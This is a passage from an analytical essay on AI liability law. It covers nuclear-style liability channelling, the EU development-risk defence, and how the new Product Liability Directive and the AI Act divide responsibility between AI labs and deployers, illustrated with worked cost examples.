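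In principle, recourse of this kind gives both firms a reason to invest in safety, but foreign suppliers stayed away, much as DuPont had left the implant market. According to *Back in Play*, from the think tank CSIS, an insurance pool set up in 2015 did not bring them back, because the cover was expensive and they still faced some of the risk. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, in *SHANTI Act*, calls the open-ended exposure to liability a key reason for their reluctance.

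In December 2025 India's parliament removed the right to recover money from suppliers for defective equipment, unless the supplier has agreed to it in a contract. The same law raised the maximum liability for the largest reactors to 30 billion rupees and opened the industry to private companies. Earlier law had allowed only state-owned firms to run nuclear plants, which was also a barrier, as World Nuclear News notes in *India's Lok Sabha passes SHANTI atomic energy bill*. If foreign suppliers return, it will be hard to tell which change caused it.

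India's experience is better evidence about whether liability makes suppliers leave a market than about whether it makes their products safer. Reactor suppliers could avoid the Indian rule by selling in countries that exempted them from liability. An AI lab could also leave if only one country made it liable, although leaving a large market would cost it much more.

### Channelling AI liability to one firm

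Copying nuclear liability rules directly would make the deployer liable, since it runs the AI system, and exempt the developer that supplied it. Trout recommends the opposite for catastrophic harm. He cites research suggesting that operators can do less to prevent harm as AI systems become more autonomous.

The worked example shows how each choice affects the other firm's spending. The deployer is the same as before and can pay only 20 of the 100 in harm.

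| Who is liable | Developer spends | Deployer spends | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the deployer | 0 | 3.47 | 25.8 |
| Only the developer | 9 | 0 | 19 |
| Developer, which recovers 20 from the deployer | 5.84 | 0.71 | 15.1 |
| Developer, with a contract that fixes both firms' safety work | 3.64 | 3.64 | **11.9** |

Channelling liability to a nuclear operator works better in practice than it does in the top row, because the operator can specify and inspect the reactor it buys, and a regulator reviews the design. A health company can't specify or inspect a language model in this way, so the top row is closer to its situation.

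Channelling liability to the developer reduces safety only slightly when the deployer could have done almost nothing to prevent the harm, as when someone uses a model's knowledge to build a weapon. It reduces safety much more when the deployer creates the danger, for instance by letting a model control part of a power grid without a way to shut it off. The developer may not know that the model is connected to the grid.

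Exempting deployers only from catastrophic claims would also have the odd result that a deployer owes damages for injuring one person but nothing for a disaster that injures thousands. Keeping the developer's right of recourse against the deployer would avoid this. Exclusive liability generally allows recourse, as Trout and colleagues point out, because it restricts only whom the victims can sue. Capping recourse, perhaps at the amount of insurance the deployer must carry, would leave the deployer with something to lose without exposing it to the open-ended claims that kept suppliers out of India.

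## Risks that nobody knew about: the development-risk defence

In the worked examples so far, firms know how likely their products are to cause harm. In practice, a lab may sell a model for a year before anyone notices a dangerous flaw in it. Under the development-risk defence in European product liability law, the producer of a defective product owes nothing if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

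The development-risk defence spares firms from liability for dangers that nobody could have found, which may seem fair. It also affects safety spending, because people often learn about a product's dangers only when somebody pays to look for them. The lab is usually best placed to look for dangers in a new AI model.

### Who pays to find out

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a hidden flaw that would cause harm of 100. A test that costs 2 reveals whether the flaw exists, and repairing it costs 3. If the developer does nothing, expected harm is 10. If it tests and repairs any flaw it finds, its expected cost is 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.3. A developer that pays for all the harm therefore runs the test.

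Now suppose the law excuses any flaw that the developer did not know about. The developer then pays nothing if it does nothing, so it saves 2.3 by staying ignorant, while the public bears the expected harm of 10.

A narrower defence excuses only flaws that nobody could have discovered. If a suitable test existed, the developer cannot use this defence, so it runs the test. Suppose nobody has invented the test yet, and the necessary research would cost 3. Without any defence, the developer would pay for the research, the test and any repair, because the total of 5.3 is less than 10. With the narrower defence, it has no financial reason to do the research, because the flaw stays undiscoverable until somebody does that research.

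| What the law excuses | A test already exists | Somebody must first invent a test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Developer tests (2.3 against 10) | Developer does the research and tests (5.3 against 10) |
| Flaws the developer did not know about | Developer does nothing | Developer does nothing |
| Flaws nobody could have discovered | Developer tests (2.3 against 10) | Developer does nothing |

Shavell analysed this problem in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). Strict liability gives a firm the right incentive to learn about a risk, because the firm pays both for the research and for any harm the research would have prevented. Under negligence, the incentive depends on how courts treat a firm that never investigated the risk. The same question arises under strict liability when the law allows a development-risk defence.

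Removing the defence would not always produce enough research. Suppose five labs sell models that might share the flaw, and the research costs 9 instead of 3. A lab acting alone would have to spend 11.3 to avoid expected damages of 10, so none does the research. The five together could avoid expected damages of 50 by spending 20.5.

A judgment-proof firm may not test even without the defence. A deployer with assets of 20 expects to lose only 2 by doing nothing, which is less than the 2.3 that testing and repair would cost.

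### Judging a product by what people learned later

Omri Ben-Shahar's 1998 paper *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* examines whether courts should judge a product by information that emerged after its sale. The answer may depend on whether that information concerns a new danger or a new way to avoid one.

Liability for dangers that come to light later gives a lab a reason to look for them sooner, as in the example above. But judging older products by later safety methods can discourage a lab from developing those methods. Suppose a lab's existing models will cause expected harm of 10 that it could not have prevented with the methods it had. The lab is considering research that costs 4 and would earn it 8 on future models. If courts would treat the new method as proof that the old models were defective, the research would also bring damages of 10, and the lab would lose 6 overall.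 If courts would judge the old models by the methods of their time, the lab would gain 4.

European law avoids most of this problem. Under the new product liability directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a better product released later does not by itself make an earlier one defective. Wagner (2026) told a committee of the German parliament in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* that a product is not defective merely because it lacks safety technology that did not exist at the relevant time. The development-risk defence therefore matters only when a product was already less safe than people could expect and nobody could have known it.

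### The case for keeping the defence

The usual argument for liability assumes that a firm can compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. *Liability for Unknown Risks*, a 2016 paper by Michael Faure, Louis Visscher and Franziska Weber, examines how far the economics of liability applies when firms do not know the risk.

Supporters of the defence argue that liability cannot improve care when no research could have revealed the flaw. The developer then expects to pay 10 whatever it does, so liability moves money to the victims without making the product safer. Victims may also be able to get compensation more cheaply from their own health or accident insurance than through a lawsuit.

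Unknown dangers are also hard to insure, because an insurer has no past claims on which to base a premium. A cautious insurer might charge 25 to cover an expected loss of 10. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*, a law firm's series on the new national laws, reports a Swedish inquiry's view that the defence helps to keep insurance costs stable, which lets firms spend more on research. Without the defence, some high-tech firms might in the worst case struggle to insure themselves against unknown dangers.

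Finally, liability for unknown risks may deter useful products. Suppose a health chatbot is worth 15 to its users but earns its developer only 8, and is expected to cause harm of 10 that nobody could prevent. The chatbot is worth having because its value to users exceeds the harm, but a developer liable for that harm would lose 2 and withdraw it. With the defence, the developer would keep selling it.

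The argument about care is the weakest of these, because nobody knows in advance which flaws research could have revealed. A developer can also take precautions against flaws it cannot identify. Suppose it first releases the model to a tenth of its users. If a flaw appears, the harm is 10 instead of 100, and the developer repairs the model before releasing it to everyone else. The expected cost falls from 10 to 0.1 × (10 + 3) = 1.3. Without the defence, a developer would accept a delay costing up to 8.7, but if it could rely on the defence, it would accept none. Monitoring a model after release and being able to withdraw it quickly help in the same way.

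Finland has had no development-risk defence for nearly four decades. According to CMS, a Finnish working group found that the country's experience did not support the fear that insurers would refuse to cover unknown risks, or that smaller firms would have to leave risky fields. The group considered the evidence on innovation uncertain. These findings are reassuring, but Finland is a small market, so its stricter rule may have little effect on international manufacturers. The findings also don't show whether manufacturers tested their products more.

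German experience suggests that the defence rarely matters in court. Wagner knows of no case in 40 years in which a manufacturer used it successfully under German law, and concludes that it has left no significant gaps in liability. But if it almost never succeeds, dropping it should not cost firms much. Its effect may also be larger than the judgments suggest, since some victims might settle for less or never sue for fear that the defence would succeed.

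The objection about useful products is more persuasive, especially for cheap services whose users gain far more than the developer earns. Even then, a subsidy could keep the service available without removing the developer's reason to look for flaws, though a government would have to decide which services to subsidise.

### What a firm has to prove

Under Article 11(1)(e) of the directive, a firm has a defence if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge "was not such that the defectiveness could be discovered". The directive replaces one from 1985 that used similar wording, so the older case law still helps to explain the defence.

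The leading case is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). British law allowed the defence if a producer of similar products could not have been expected to discover the defect. The European Commission complained that this turned strict liability into negligence, because a firm could escape liability by showing it had taken its industry's usual precautions.

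The court held that the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available, whatever the industry's practices and standards are. The law presumes that producers have this knowledge, even if they do not, as long as it was accessible when the product went into circulation. The court still dismissed the Commission's complaint, partly because the Commission could not point to any British judgment that misapplied the law.

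The European Court of Justice left national courts to decide what "accessible" means. Giuseppe Tesauro, the Advocate General who advised the court, had contrasted an American researcher's article in an international English-language journal with a study published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal. He thought a European producer should have known about the American article but might reasonably have missed the Chinese study. Machine translation and online search have since made such studies much easier to find, so this part of the defence is probably harder to prove now.

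The burden of proof also protects the incentive to test, because the firm has to prove that the flaw was undiscoverable, and a court that remains unsure should reject the defence. If the developer skips the test, which costs 2, doing nothing is cheaper only if the chance that a court mistakenly treats the flaw as undiscoverable is above 77%.

### Learning about a flaw after the sale

Under the 1985 directive, the defence depended only on what people knew when the product went into circulation. The new directive also refers to the period in which the product is within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if, for example, it can supply software updates itself or through another firm. A lab that runs its model on its own servers therefore keeps control for as long as it offers the model.

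Suppose nobody could have discovered a flaw when a model was released, but researchers publish a test for it halfway through the model's life. Of the expected harm of 10, 5 is still to come. Under the old rule, the lab could do nothing and still rely on the defence, but under the new rule it can expect to pay for the remaining 5, so it spends 2.3 on testing and repair.

This result depends on how courts read the word "or". The directive refers to knowledge at the time of release "or" during the period of control, and a firm might argue that it can choose the earlier date. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), Germany's bill for a new product liability act, rejects that reading. Under its explanatory notes, the relevant date is when the product leaves the manufacturer's control, so a manufacturer still in control must follow scientific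 progress and, where necessary, correct defects that become discoverable. This interpretation makes more sense, because otherwise the reference to control would add almost nothing.

The directive does not itself require firms to supply updates, as the German government also points out, so a lab may leave a flaw unfixed and pay for the harm.

It is less clear whether the developer of an open-weight model sold commercially still controls it after release. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. A court might decide that being able to offer an update is enough for control, or that control ended when customers downloaded the model. If control has ended, the developer has less reason to look for flaws after release, although it may be the only firm that can repair them properly.

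### Known dangers that nobody can spot in time

Courts have also disagreed about what a firm must have been unable to discover. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English court heard claims from patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period covered by the claims they had no test to identify the infected bags. The judge held that knowing about the danger was enough to rule out the defence. In 1999 an Amsterdam court had allowed the defence in a similar case about blood infected with HIV.

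German law comes closer to the English approach. According to Wagner, Germany's highest civil court allows the defence for faults in a product's design or instructions, but not for production faults that affect individual items. The court ruled on this in a case about an exploding bottle of mineral water. Manufacturers knew that a few bottles would have invisible cracks, and had to pay even if no inspection could find them all.

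A language model raises both kinds of problem. Every copy of a model is the same, so a flaw created in training looks like a design fault, for which German courts allow the defence. But a single wrong answer among thousands of good ones is more like an infected bag of blood, because developers know that their models sometimes invent facts, even if they can't predict which answer will be wrong.

Under the English approach, neither firm could easily use the defence in the kidney case, because people have long known that chatbots give confident but unsafe advice. (Wagner thinks that European product liability does not cover a chatbot's wrong advice at all.) The defence would matter more for behaviour that nobody had seen before, such as a new way for two AI agents to fail when they work together.

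### Which countries keep the defence

Article 18 lets countries depart from the defence in two ways. A country whose existing law makes firms pay for undiscoverable defects can keep that law if it notifies the European Commission by 9 December 2026. A country can also introduce a new exception, but only for specific categories of product and only if it shows that the exception is proportionate and serves the public interest. It must then wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion.

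| Country | Is the defence available? | Progress of the new law |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | No | Draft published in February 2026 |
| Luxembourg | No, under existing law | No significant progress by June 2026 |
| France | Yes, under existing law, except for products derived from the human body | No significant progress by June 2026 |
| Germany | Yes, except for some genetically modified products | Passed in October 2026 |
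| Hungary | Yes, with limits for medicines | Passed in December 2025 |

Most other countries that have published bills keep the defence, some with exceptions for particular industries. The law firm Covington's survey (2025, updated June 2026) lists Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) is the source for Hungary's limits and for the lack of progress in France and Luxembourg. If France and Luxembourg miss the deadline, their courts will mostly have to keep applying the old laws, because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties.

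Germany's new act applies from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). The government's bill excluded the defence for authorised products that contain genetically modified organisms, if genetic engineering caused the defect. The stated reason was that genetic engineering could cause harm that nobody foresaw during development, and that victims should still be compensated.

The same reasoning seems to apply to AI models. Wagner sees no reason to extend the exception to other fields, and argues that any liability for undiscoverable defects should cover all products. Article 18 does not allow Germany to introduce such a general rule. A general rule would be simpler, but the developer of a general-purpose model usually has better access to it and more opportunity to study it than anyone else. This makes the incentive to do research more important for AI than for most products,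 and could justify a separate rule.

A country acting alone would change little, however, because European courts usually decide product liability cases under the law of the victim's home country. Finland and Luxembourg have about 1.4% of the EU's population. If the harm from an undiscoverable flaw were spread evenly across the EU, a developer would expect to pay only about 0.14 under their laws, compared with the 5.3 it would cost to do the research, run the test and repair any flaw. If Germany also dropped the defence for AI, the expected payment would rise to about 2. Only a change across most of the EU would give the developer enough reason to do the research.

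### What a lab knows and what a deployer can know

The objective test creates a problem when applied to a lab, because the lab largely produces the knowledge by which the court will judge it. Outsiders can query the model but usually can't examine its training data or internals. If the lab never studies a particular danger, there may be no scientific knowledge about it.

The scope of the defence depends largely on what courts mean by "could be discovered". Suppose a flaw shows up in one conversation out of 100,000. A lab that simulated 300,000 conversations would have about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At a cent per conversation, this would cost $3,000. If courts treat a flaw as discoverable whenever an affordable test would have revealed it, labs could rarely use the defence. But someone still has to recognise that an answer is dangerous, and a lab might argue that it had no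 scientific reason to look for that kind of danger.

The broader reading gives labs a better incentive, because under the narrower one a lab can protect itself by not investigating a new kind of danger. A court could limit this problem by asking whether a lab using the best available methods would have found the flaw, even if nobody had yet applied those methods to this model.

The law presumes that a deployer knows the most advanced accessible research, even if it is a health company with twenty employees, none of whom has read a paper on AI safety. This gives deployers a reason to follow the research, pay for outside testing or ask the developer for its results. It can also lead many deployers to pay for a test that the developer could have run once for all of them.

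The accessibility requirement may protect the deployer from liability for flaws that only the lab knows about. Suppose the lab's private tests show that the model ignores kidney disease, and the lab tells nobody. The lab can hardly claim that the flaw was undiscoverable, and a court can order it to disclose relevant evidence. The deployer could argue that it had no access to the results, but the defence would still fail if published research revealed the same danger or if the deployer could have found it by testing its own product. If the deployer succeeds, the lab pays for the harm. This is a good result because the lab could have repaired the model, but a contract that makes the deployer reimburse the lab would reverse it.

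Once a lab's safety report describes a failure, deployers that use the model can no longer say they had no means of knowing about it, so they have a reason to add safeguards or choose another model. The lab has already lost the defence for any flaw it has found, and it may want to publish because its customers may then share the damages. But victims' lawyers can use the report, as they can use the lab's internal records.

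If a lab publishes the test from the example, the flaw also becomes discoverable in its rivals' models, so each rival has a reason to spend 2.3 on testing and repair. A lab with strong safety research might welcome this, because it raises its rivals' costs. But if all the labs expect testing to be expensive, they may prefer that nobody publishes.

Universities and public testing institutes do not share that interest. Suppose one of them spends 3 on developing the test and publishes it, and five labs sell models that might have the flaw. Each lab then spends 2.3 instead of relying on the defence, so the total cost, including the research, is 14.5, compared with an expected harm of 50 without the research. Where the defence remains, governments have a good reason to pay for research into new dangers, provided the results reach the labs and deployers that need them.

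## What the European rules do

The development-risk defence is one exception in a much wider set of European rules, which let an injured person sue both the developer and the deployer of an AI product. The European Union's new product liability directive covers products that firms first put on the EU market after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive, which left unclear whether software was a product, still governs older ones. A chatbot on sale by that date stays under the old rules unless an update changes it so much that the law treats it as a new product.

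The directive works through national laws. Germany's law is ready in time and is the country's first comprehensive reform of product liability since 1989, according to Nicolas. But France's and Luxembourg's laws may be late.

Suppose the health company and the kidney patient are in Germany, the lab is in the United States, and the company launches its chatbot in January 2027. The patient has to prove that a product was defective, that she suffered a kind of damage the directive covers, and that the defect caused the damage, but she doesn't have to prove carelessness.

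### The chatbot as a product, the model as a component

Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) counts software as a product. The directive's recitals, the explanatory notes at the front, add that this applies whether people install the software or use it over the internet. They also treat the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer, which in the kidney case is the health company.

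But the directive does not cover services or mere information, and a chatbot resembles both. To separate software from services, the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) proposes asking who uses the software, which depends on who chose it for the task, who decides when to run it, who types the input and who checks the output. In the kidney case the patient does all of these, so the chatbot is a product. If a hospital used an AI system to examine her scans, it would be providing a service. She could still sue the system's developer over a defect, but she would have to prove a professional failure under national law to hold the hospital liable, as IAPP's *AI as product vs AI as service* explains.

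The exclusion of information is harder to apply. In 2021 the EU's top court refused to apply product liability to a newspaper that had printed harmful health advice. Wagner would extend that exclusion to AI, so the directive would not cover a chatbot's wrong advice. The European Law Institute would exclude only information that software passes on unchanged. A platform would then be liable for a mistaken skin remedy recipe written by its AI, but not for one written by a user. The Institute's reading fits the recitals better, because they make manufacturers responsible for the harmful behaviour of systems designed to learn. If Wagner is right, the directive gives neither the developer nor the deployer a reason to improve the chatbot's answers, but the rest of this section assumes he is wrong.

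A component is any item, including a digital service, that a product contains or connects to. A digital service counts if the product could not perform one of its functions without it. The chatbot cannot answer questions without the lab's model, so the model seems to qualify even if the company reaches it through an online interface. Article 8 makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the product's manufacturer if the product's manufacturer built in or connected the component, or agreed to someone else doing so.

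The lab could still dispute this by arguing that it sells access to a service, whereas the directive defines a manufacturer as someone who makes a product. That argument looks weak, since the recitals expressly include software supplied as an online service, but no court has ruled on it. If the lab won, the health company alone would be liable, and the total cost in the worked example would rise from 12.7 under an equal split to 19.

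A court deciding how much safety people may expect from the chatbot considers the needs of its intended users. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so the company has to make the answers safer and gains little from a notice that the chatbot doesn't replace a doctor.

According to the European Law Institute, the patient may not have to examine the code or show that a safer version was possible. Courts would then judge the chatbot by its behaviour, and both firms would have a reason to do safety work that a court could never observe directly. But the chatbot doesn't have to be free of errors. Lawyers still disagree about whether courts may weigh the cost of making it safer. Doing so would bring the rule closer to negligence.

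### Evidence from inside the lab

A patient can hardly find out for herself how a lab trained its model. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, Article 9 requires a defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court has to protect trade secrets, but it can make the firm compile its data into a new document. If the firm doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes the product was defective.

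Article 10 adds other presumptions. A court presumes a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If a defect typically causes the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes that it caused the damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and she does not have to explain how the AI works. A firm can rebut any of these presumptions.

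Easier proof raises the share of harm that firms expect to pay for. In the single-firm example, raising that share from a quarter to half would increase safety spending from $4,000 to about $6,100 a year and cut the chance of injury from 2% to 1.4%.

The rules put pressure mainly on the lab, because it holds most of the evidence. The health company can't disclose training records it has never seen, so the patient has a reason to sue the lab too. If she sues only the health company, it may have to rebut a presumption about a model it cannot inspect, so it has a reason to demand test results from the lab before buying access.

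A lab that never tested its model on kidney patients has no bad results to disclose, but it also has no test evidence to rebut a presumption, so skipping the tests becomes less attractive. The size of this effect depends largely on how readily courts find that proof is too difficult. Christiane Wendehorst, one of the European Law Institute's main authors, called the provision a "loose cannon" in an interview for *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* (Bertuzzi, 2024).

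### The lab's defence

Under Article 11(1)(f), a component manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect in the finished product is due to that product's design or to the product manufacturer's instructions to it. The lab would argue that the health company designed a chatbot that gave out doses without asking about other illnesses. The patient would reply that the model fails to ask about them wherever anyone uses it.

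The directive doesn't specify what happens when both firms contributed to the defect. If any design fault by the company released the lab from liability, the company would usually pay alone. The total cost in the worked example would then be 19, or 25.8 if the company could pay only 20 of the 100 in damages. If the lab instead had to prove that the company's design was the sole cause of the defect, the lab would remain liable in the kidney case, and both firms would have a reason to act. This second reading also fits the recitals better, because under them both manufacturers should be liable when a defective component causes harm.

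Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, suggest tracing the fault by having the lab keep a copy of the original model and run the dangerous question on it. If the original answers safely, the customer's changes are probably at fault. They also recommend that the lab test the model under general conditions and the customer test it in its own setting. The defence gives both firms a reason to do this, because each can use its results against the other.

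The comparison doesn't settle every case, because an original model that gives the same bad answer might have been safe in a product that checked its answers. Hacker and Holweg would generally not hold the lab liable for risks that arise only from how a customer uses the model, unless, for example, the lab failed to warn of known limitations. A lab could then protect itself cheaply by writing customers longer warnings, which would make patients safer only if the customers acted on them.

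### Updates and fine-tuning

A manufacturer normally isn't liable for a defect that arises after the product goes on sale. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software, a connected service or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. Updates count as within its control even if it has agreed to let another firm supply them.

Suppose the lab updates its model and the chatbot starts recommending higher doses. The lab and the health company are both liable for the new fault, even if nobody told the company about the update. The recitals describe a similar case, in which a television maker is liable alongside the maker of a video app that becomes defective after the sale. This gives the lab a reason to test every new version and the company a reason to retest its chatbot after each one. The company could instead ask for a version that never changes, but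 it might then be liable for failing to install a safety update.

A representative of the US Chamber of Commerce told Bertuzzi that this idea of control ignores that software keeps developing and how much its features depend on use. That is a fair description of the difficulty, but a firm that can still change a product can usually also repair it, which is a good reason to keep the firm liable.

Under Article 8(2) of the directive, a firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. The health company is already the manufacturer of its chatbot, so this rule matters mainly for the lab, which may no longer be liable for the model once the company has fine-tuned it.

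As Bertuzzi explains, the lab would have to prove that the modification happened outside its control. That is difficult if the company fine-tuned the model through the lab's service, because the lab agreed to the change and still runs the model. It is much easier if the company downloaded the weights and retrained the model itself. The rule thus gives a lab a reason to check the fine-tuning it hosts, but also a reason to prefer that customers fine-tune models elsewhere.

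Whether a modification is substantial depends on product safety law. Hacker and Holweg would use the same test as the EU's AI Act, so that a firm responsible for a modified model under that law would also be its manufacturer under the directive. The European Commission's AI Office has proposed a threshold of one-third of the computing power used to train the original model. A health company that fine-tuned a model on transcripts of friendly nurses would use far less, but the fine-tuning might still weaken the model's safety training. Hacker and Holweg would therefore also count any change that significantly increases the risk, however little computing power it took. Their test is better for safety because it gives the company a reason to check the effects of its fine-tuning.

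A firm that modified a product is not liable if it proves that the defect relates to a part the modification did not affect. This defence works for a car with new tyres, but fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on subjects far from those in the new data. A company that wants to rely on the defence should record how the model behaved before fine-tuning.

### Developers outside the EU

If the lab is outside the EU, the patient can also sue the importer of its model or the lab's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, she can sue a firm that does at least two of the following for the product: store it, package it, address it or dispatch it. This last option is of little use for software, because software doesn't have to be stored or shipped.

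These rules add little in the kidney case, because the German health company is liable anyway. They matter more when an American company sells a chatbot directly to European users. An app store that offers the chatbot is liable only if two conditions are met. The store must give customers the impression that the app is supplied by the store itself or by a trader under its authority, and it must then fail to identify a responsible firm in the EU or its own supplier within a month. This encourages app stores to find out who their sellers are, but not to test the apps.

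An importer or representative will want the foreign lab to promise to cover its losses. If it can enforce that promise, the lab still has a reason to invest in safety. If nobody can collect from the lab, the European deployer bears the whole cost, which gives it a reason to choose a lab with assets in Europe, even at a higher price.

### Who pays first and who recovers the money

Article 12 makes the two firms jointly and severally liable. The patient will probably start with the health company, since she knows its name and can sue it in her own country, and then collect from the lab whatever the company cannot pay.

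Article 15 prevents the firms from limiting the patient's claim by contract, so a clause capping a lab's liability at a year's fees does not affect her. Under Article 13, the firms owe her the full amount even if a third party contributed to the harm, for example by exploiting a security flaw in the chatbot. Both firms therefore have a reason to defend the product against attackers rather than count on blaming them later. A court may reduce the damages if the patient was careless, perhaps by ignoring the chatbot's question about kidney disease.

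The firm that has paid can then seek recourse from the other under Article 14, but the directive leaves each firm's share of the compensation to national law. A contract can also change the shares. The table applies these rules to the worked example, in which the harm is 100.

| Situation | Lab finally pays | Deployer finally pays | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both can pay, and national law splits the damages equally | 50 | 50 | **12.7** |
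| Both can pay, but the deployer has promised to reimburse the lab | 0 | 100 | 19 |
| Deployer is worth 20, with or without that promise | 80 | 20 | 15.1 |
| Nobody can collect from the lab, and the deployer can pay | 0 | 100 | 19 |
| Nobody can collect from the lab, and the deployer is worth 20 | 0 | 20 | 25.8 |

If a deployer has promised to reimburse the lab for damages but is too poor to do so, the lab has to pay most of them itself. It then invests in safety, so the product is safer than it would be if the deployer could pay. The directive may therefore raise labs' safety spending most when their customers are small. A large customer that can honour its indemnity removes that incentive, unless it uses the contract to demand safety work from the lab.

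To support innovation by small software firms, Article 12(2) lets a manufacturer that builds another firm's software into its product agree by contract to waive its right of recourse if the supplier is a small enterprise. Suppose a carmaker uses a driving model from a start-up worth 20. If the carmaker has waived recourse and victims sue only the carmaker, the start-up pays no damages, and the total cost is 19 instead of 15.1. A large carmaker can probably avoid this by writing safety requirements into the contract and checking the start-up's work.

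The waiver does not stop a victim from suing the start-up directly. Eligibility depends on the combined size of the supplier and any linked firms when the supplier puts the software on the market. An AI developer can therefore keep the protection for an early model after growing into a large company, but a small subsidiary of a large company cannot claim it.

Small customers of large suppliers get no similar protection. Bertuzzi warns that AI companies could ask customers to waive recourse in licence agreements, leaving small businesses to pay for a large lab's defects. A health company could argue that the directive allows such waivers only for small suppliers, but a court might still enforce the waiver because the directive leaves most questions of recourse to national law. Restricting waivers that favour large labs would make more sense for safety, because those labs have the money and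 technical access to improve their models.

### Losses and software that the directive leaves out

The directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| What happened | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A patient's kidneys fail, or a user develops a recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| A user feels anxious but is not ill | No |
| A faulty app destroys somebody's family photos | Yes, if restoring them costs money |
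| An investor loses savings because of flawed investment software | No |
| A robot damages a machine used only for business | No |
| An AI agent deletes a company's database | No |
| An AI system discriminates against a job applicant or leaks personal data | No |

For losses the directive doesn't cover, victims must rely on contracts, data protection law or national liability rules, which often require proof of fault. Makers of a health chatbot therefore have a stronger reason to invest in safety than makers of an AI financial adviser or coding agent, even if all three products use the same model. Businesses that buy AI can often claim only under labs' standard contracts, which cap the amount.

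The directive also excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. If the health company builds such a model into its chatbot, it is liable for the model's defects and cannot recover from the developer under the directive. The company therefore has a strong reason to test the model but may lack the skill to fix it.

Charging for software makes it commercial, and so does collecting personal data in return, unless the data are used only to improve the software's security or compatibility. Putting software in a public repository does not by itself make it commercial. It is less clear whether a model is commercial when a large company gives it away to attract customers to its paid services. The licence may also restrict use too much for the model to count as open-source. If courts read the exception broadly, labs could avoid liability for a model by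 giving it away, even when they hope to profit from it indirectly.

### How the AI Act divides the work

The AI Act sets safety duties in advance, while the directive provides for compensation after harm occurs. Hacker and Holweg stress that the Act distinguishes models from the systems that firms build on them, and gives each firm duties according to its role.

| Firm | Role under the AI Act | Main duties |
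|---|---|---|
| Lab that trains the model | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and inform firms that build on it; for the most capable models, also assess and reduce large-scale risks, test for weaknesses and report incidents |
| Health company | Provider of an AI system | Be transparent with users; if the system is high-risk, also manage its risks and show that it meets the rules |
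| Clinic that uses the chatbot | Deployer | Narrower duties about how it uses the system |
| Firm that substantially modifies a model | Probably the provider of the modified model | A model provider's duties for what it changed |

The last row follows Hacker and Holweg's interpretation, because the Act is unclear about firms that modify general-purpose models. Firms can also take on duties by changing a system's purpose. For example, a company that uses ChatGPT to screen job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if a person checks the results.

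Article 10 of the directive lets a victim use a breach of the AI Act to help show that a product was defective. Suppose the health chatbot is a high-risk system and the company skipped the required risk management. If the patient proves this and the court accepts that the duty was meant to prevent injuries like hers, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Skipping the work becomes more expensive because the company could lose a lawsuit as well as pay a fine.

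This route works less well against the lab. Rules about documentation or copyright are not obviously meant to prevent kidney failure, and the strictest duties for model providers concern risks to society as a whole. Bertuzzi notes that a lab that does not tell its customers about a relevant limitation might face a presumption of defect. But because the rules for applications are much stricter, a defect will usually be easier to prove in an application than in a model. The AI Act therefore adds more to the deployer's liability than to the lab's.

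In 2026 the EU weakened this effect by postponing the rules for high-risk systems. Until those rules apply, the patient cannot use a breach of them to establish a defect. She can still use the directive's other presumptions or show that the chatbot broke another safety law. The delay gives the health company less reason to complete the Act's procedures early, but almost as much reason as before to prevent injuries. Complying with the rules would not have protected it from liability anyway, unless compliance itself caused the defect.

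The duties of model providers already apply. The AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). It can now demand information about a lab's safety practices and impose fines. For now, the Act therefore puts more pressure on large labs than on many of the firms that build on their models.

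### The argument over a second directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims whose claims depend on fault. It would have harmonised the rules on evidence and the burden of proof without introducing strict liability. It might have encouraged care in cases the product liability directive does not cover, such as discrimination by an AI system. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. Hacker and Holweg think the withdrawal left a significant gap and may have been hasty.

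The European Parliament returned to the subject on 22 October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the proposal back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. She wants a new law that also covers harm done while companies develop and test their models. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules and that Europe needs less regulation.

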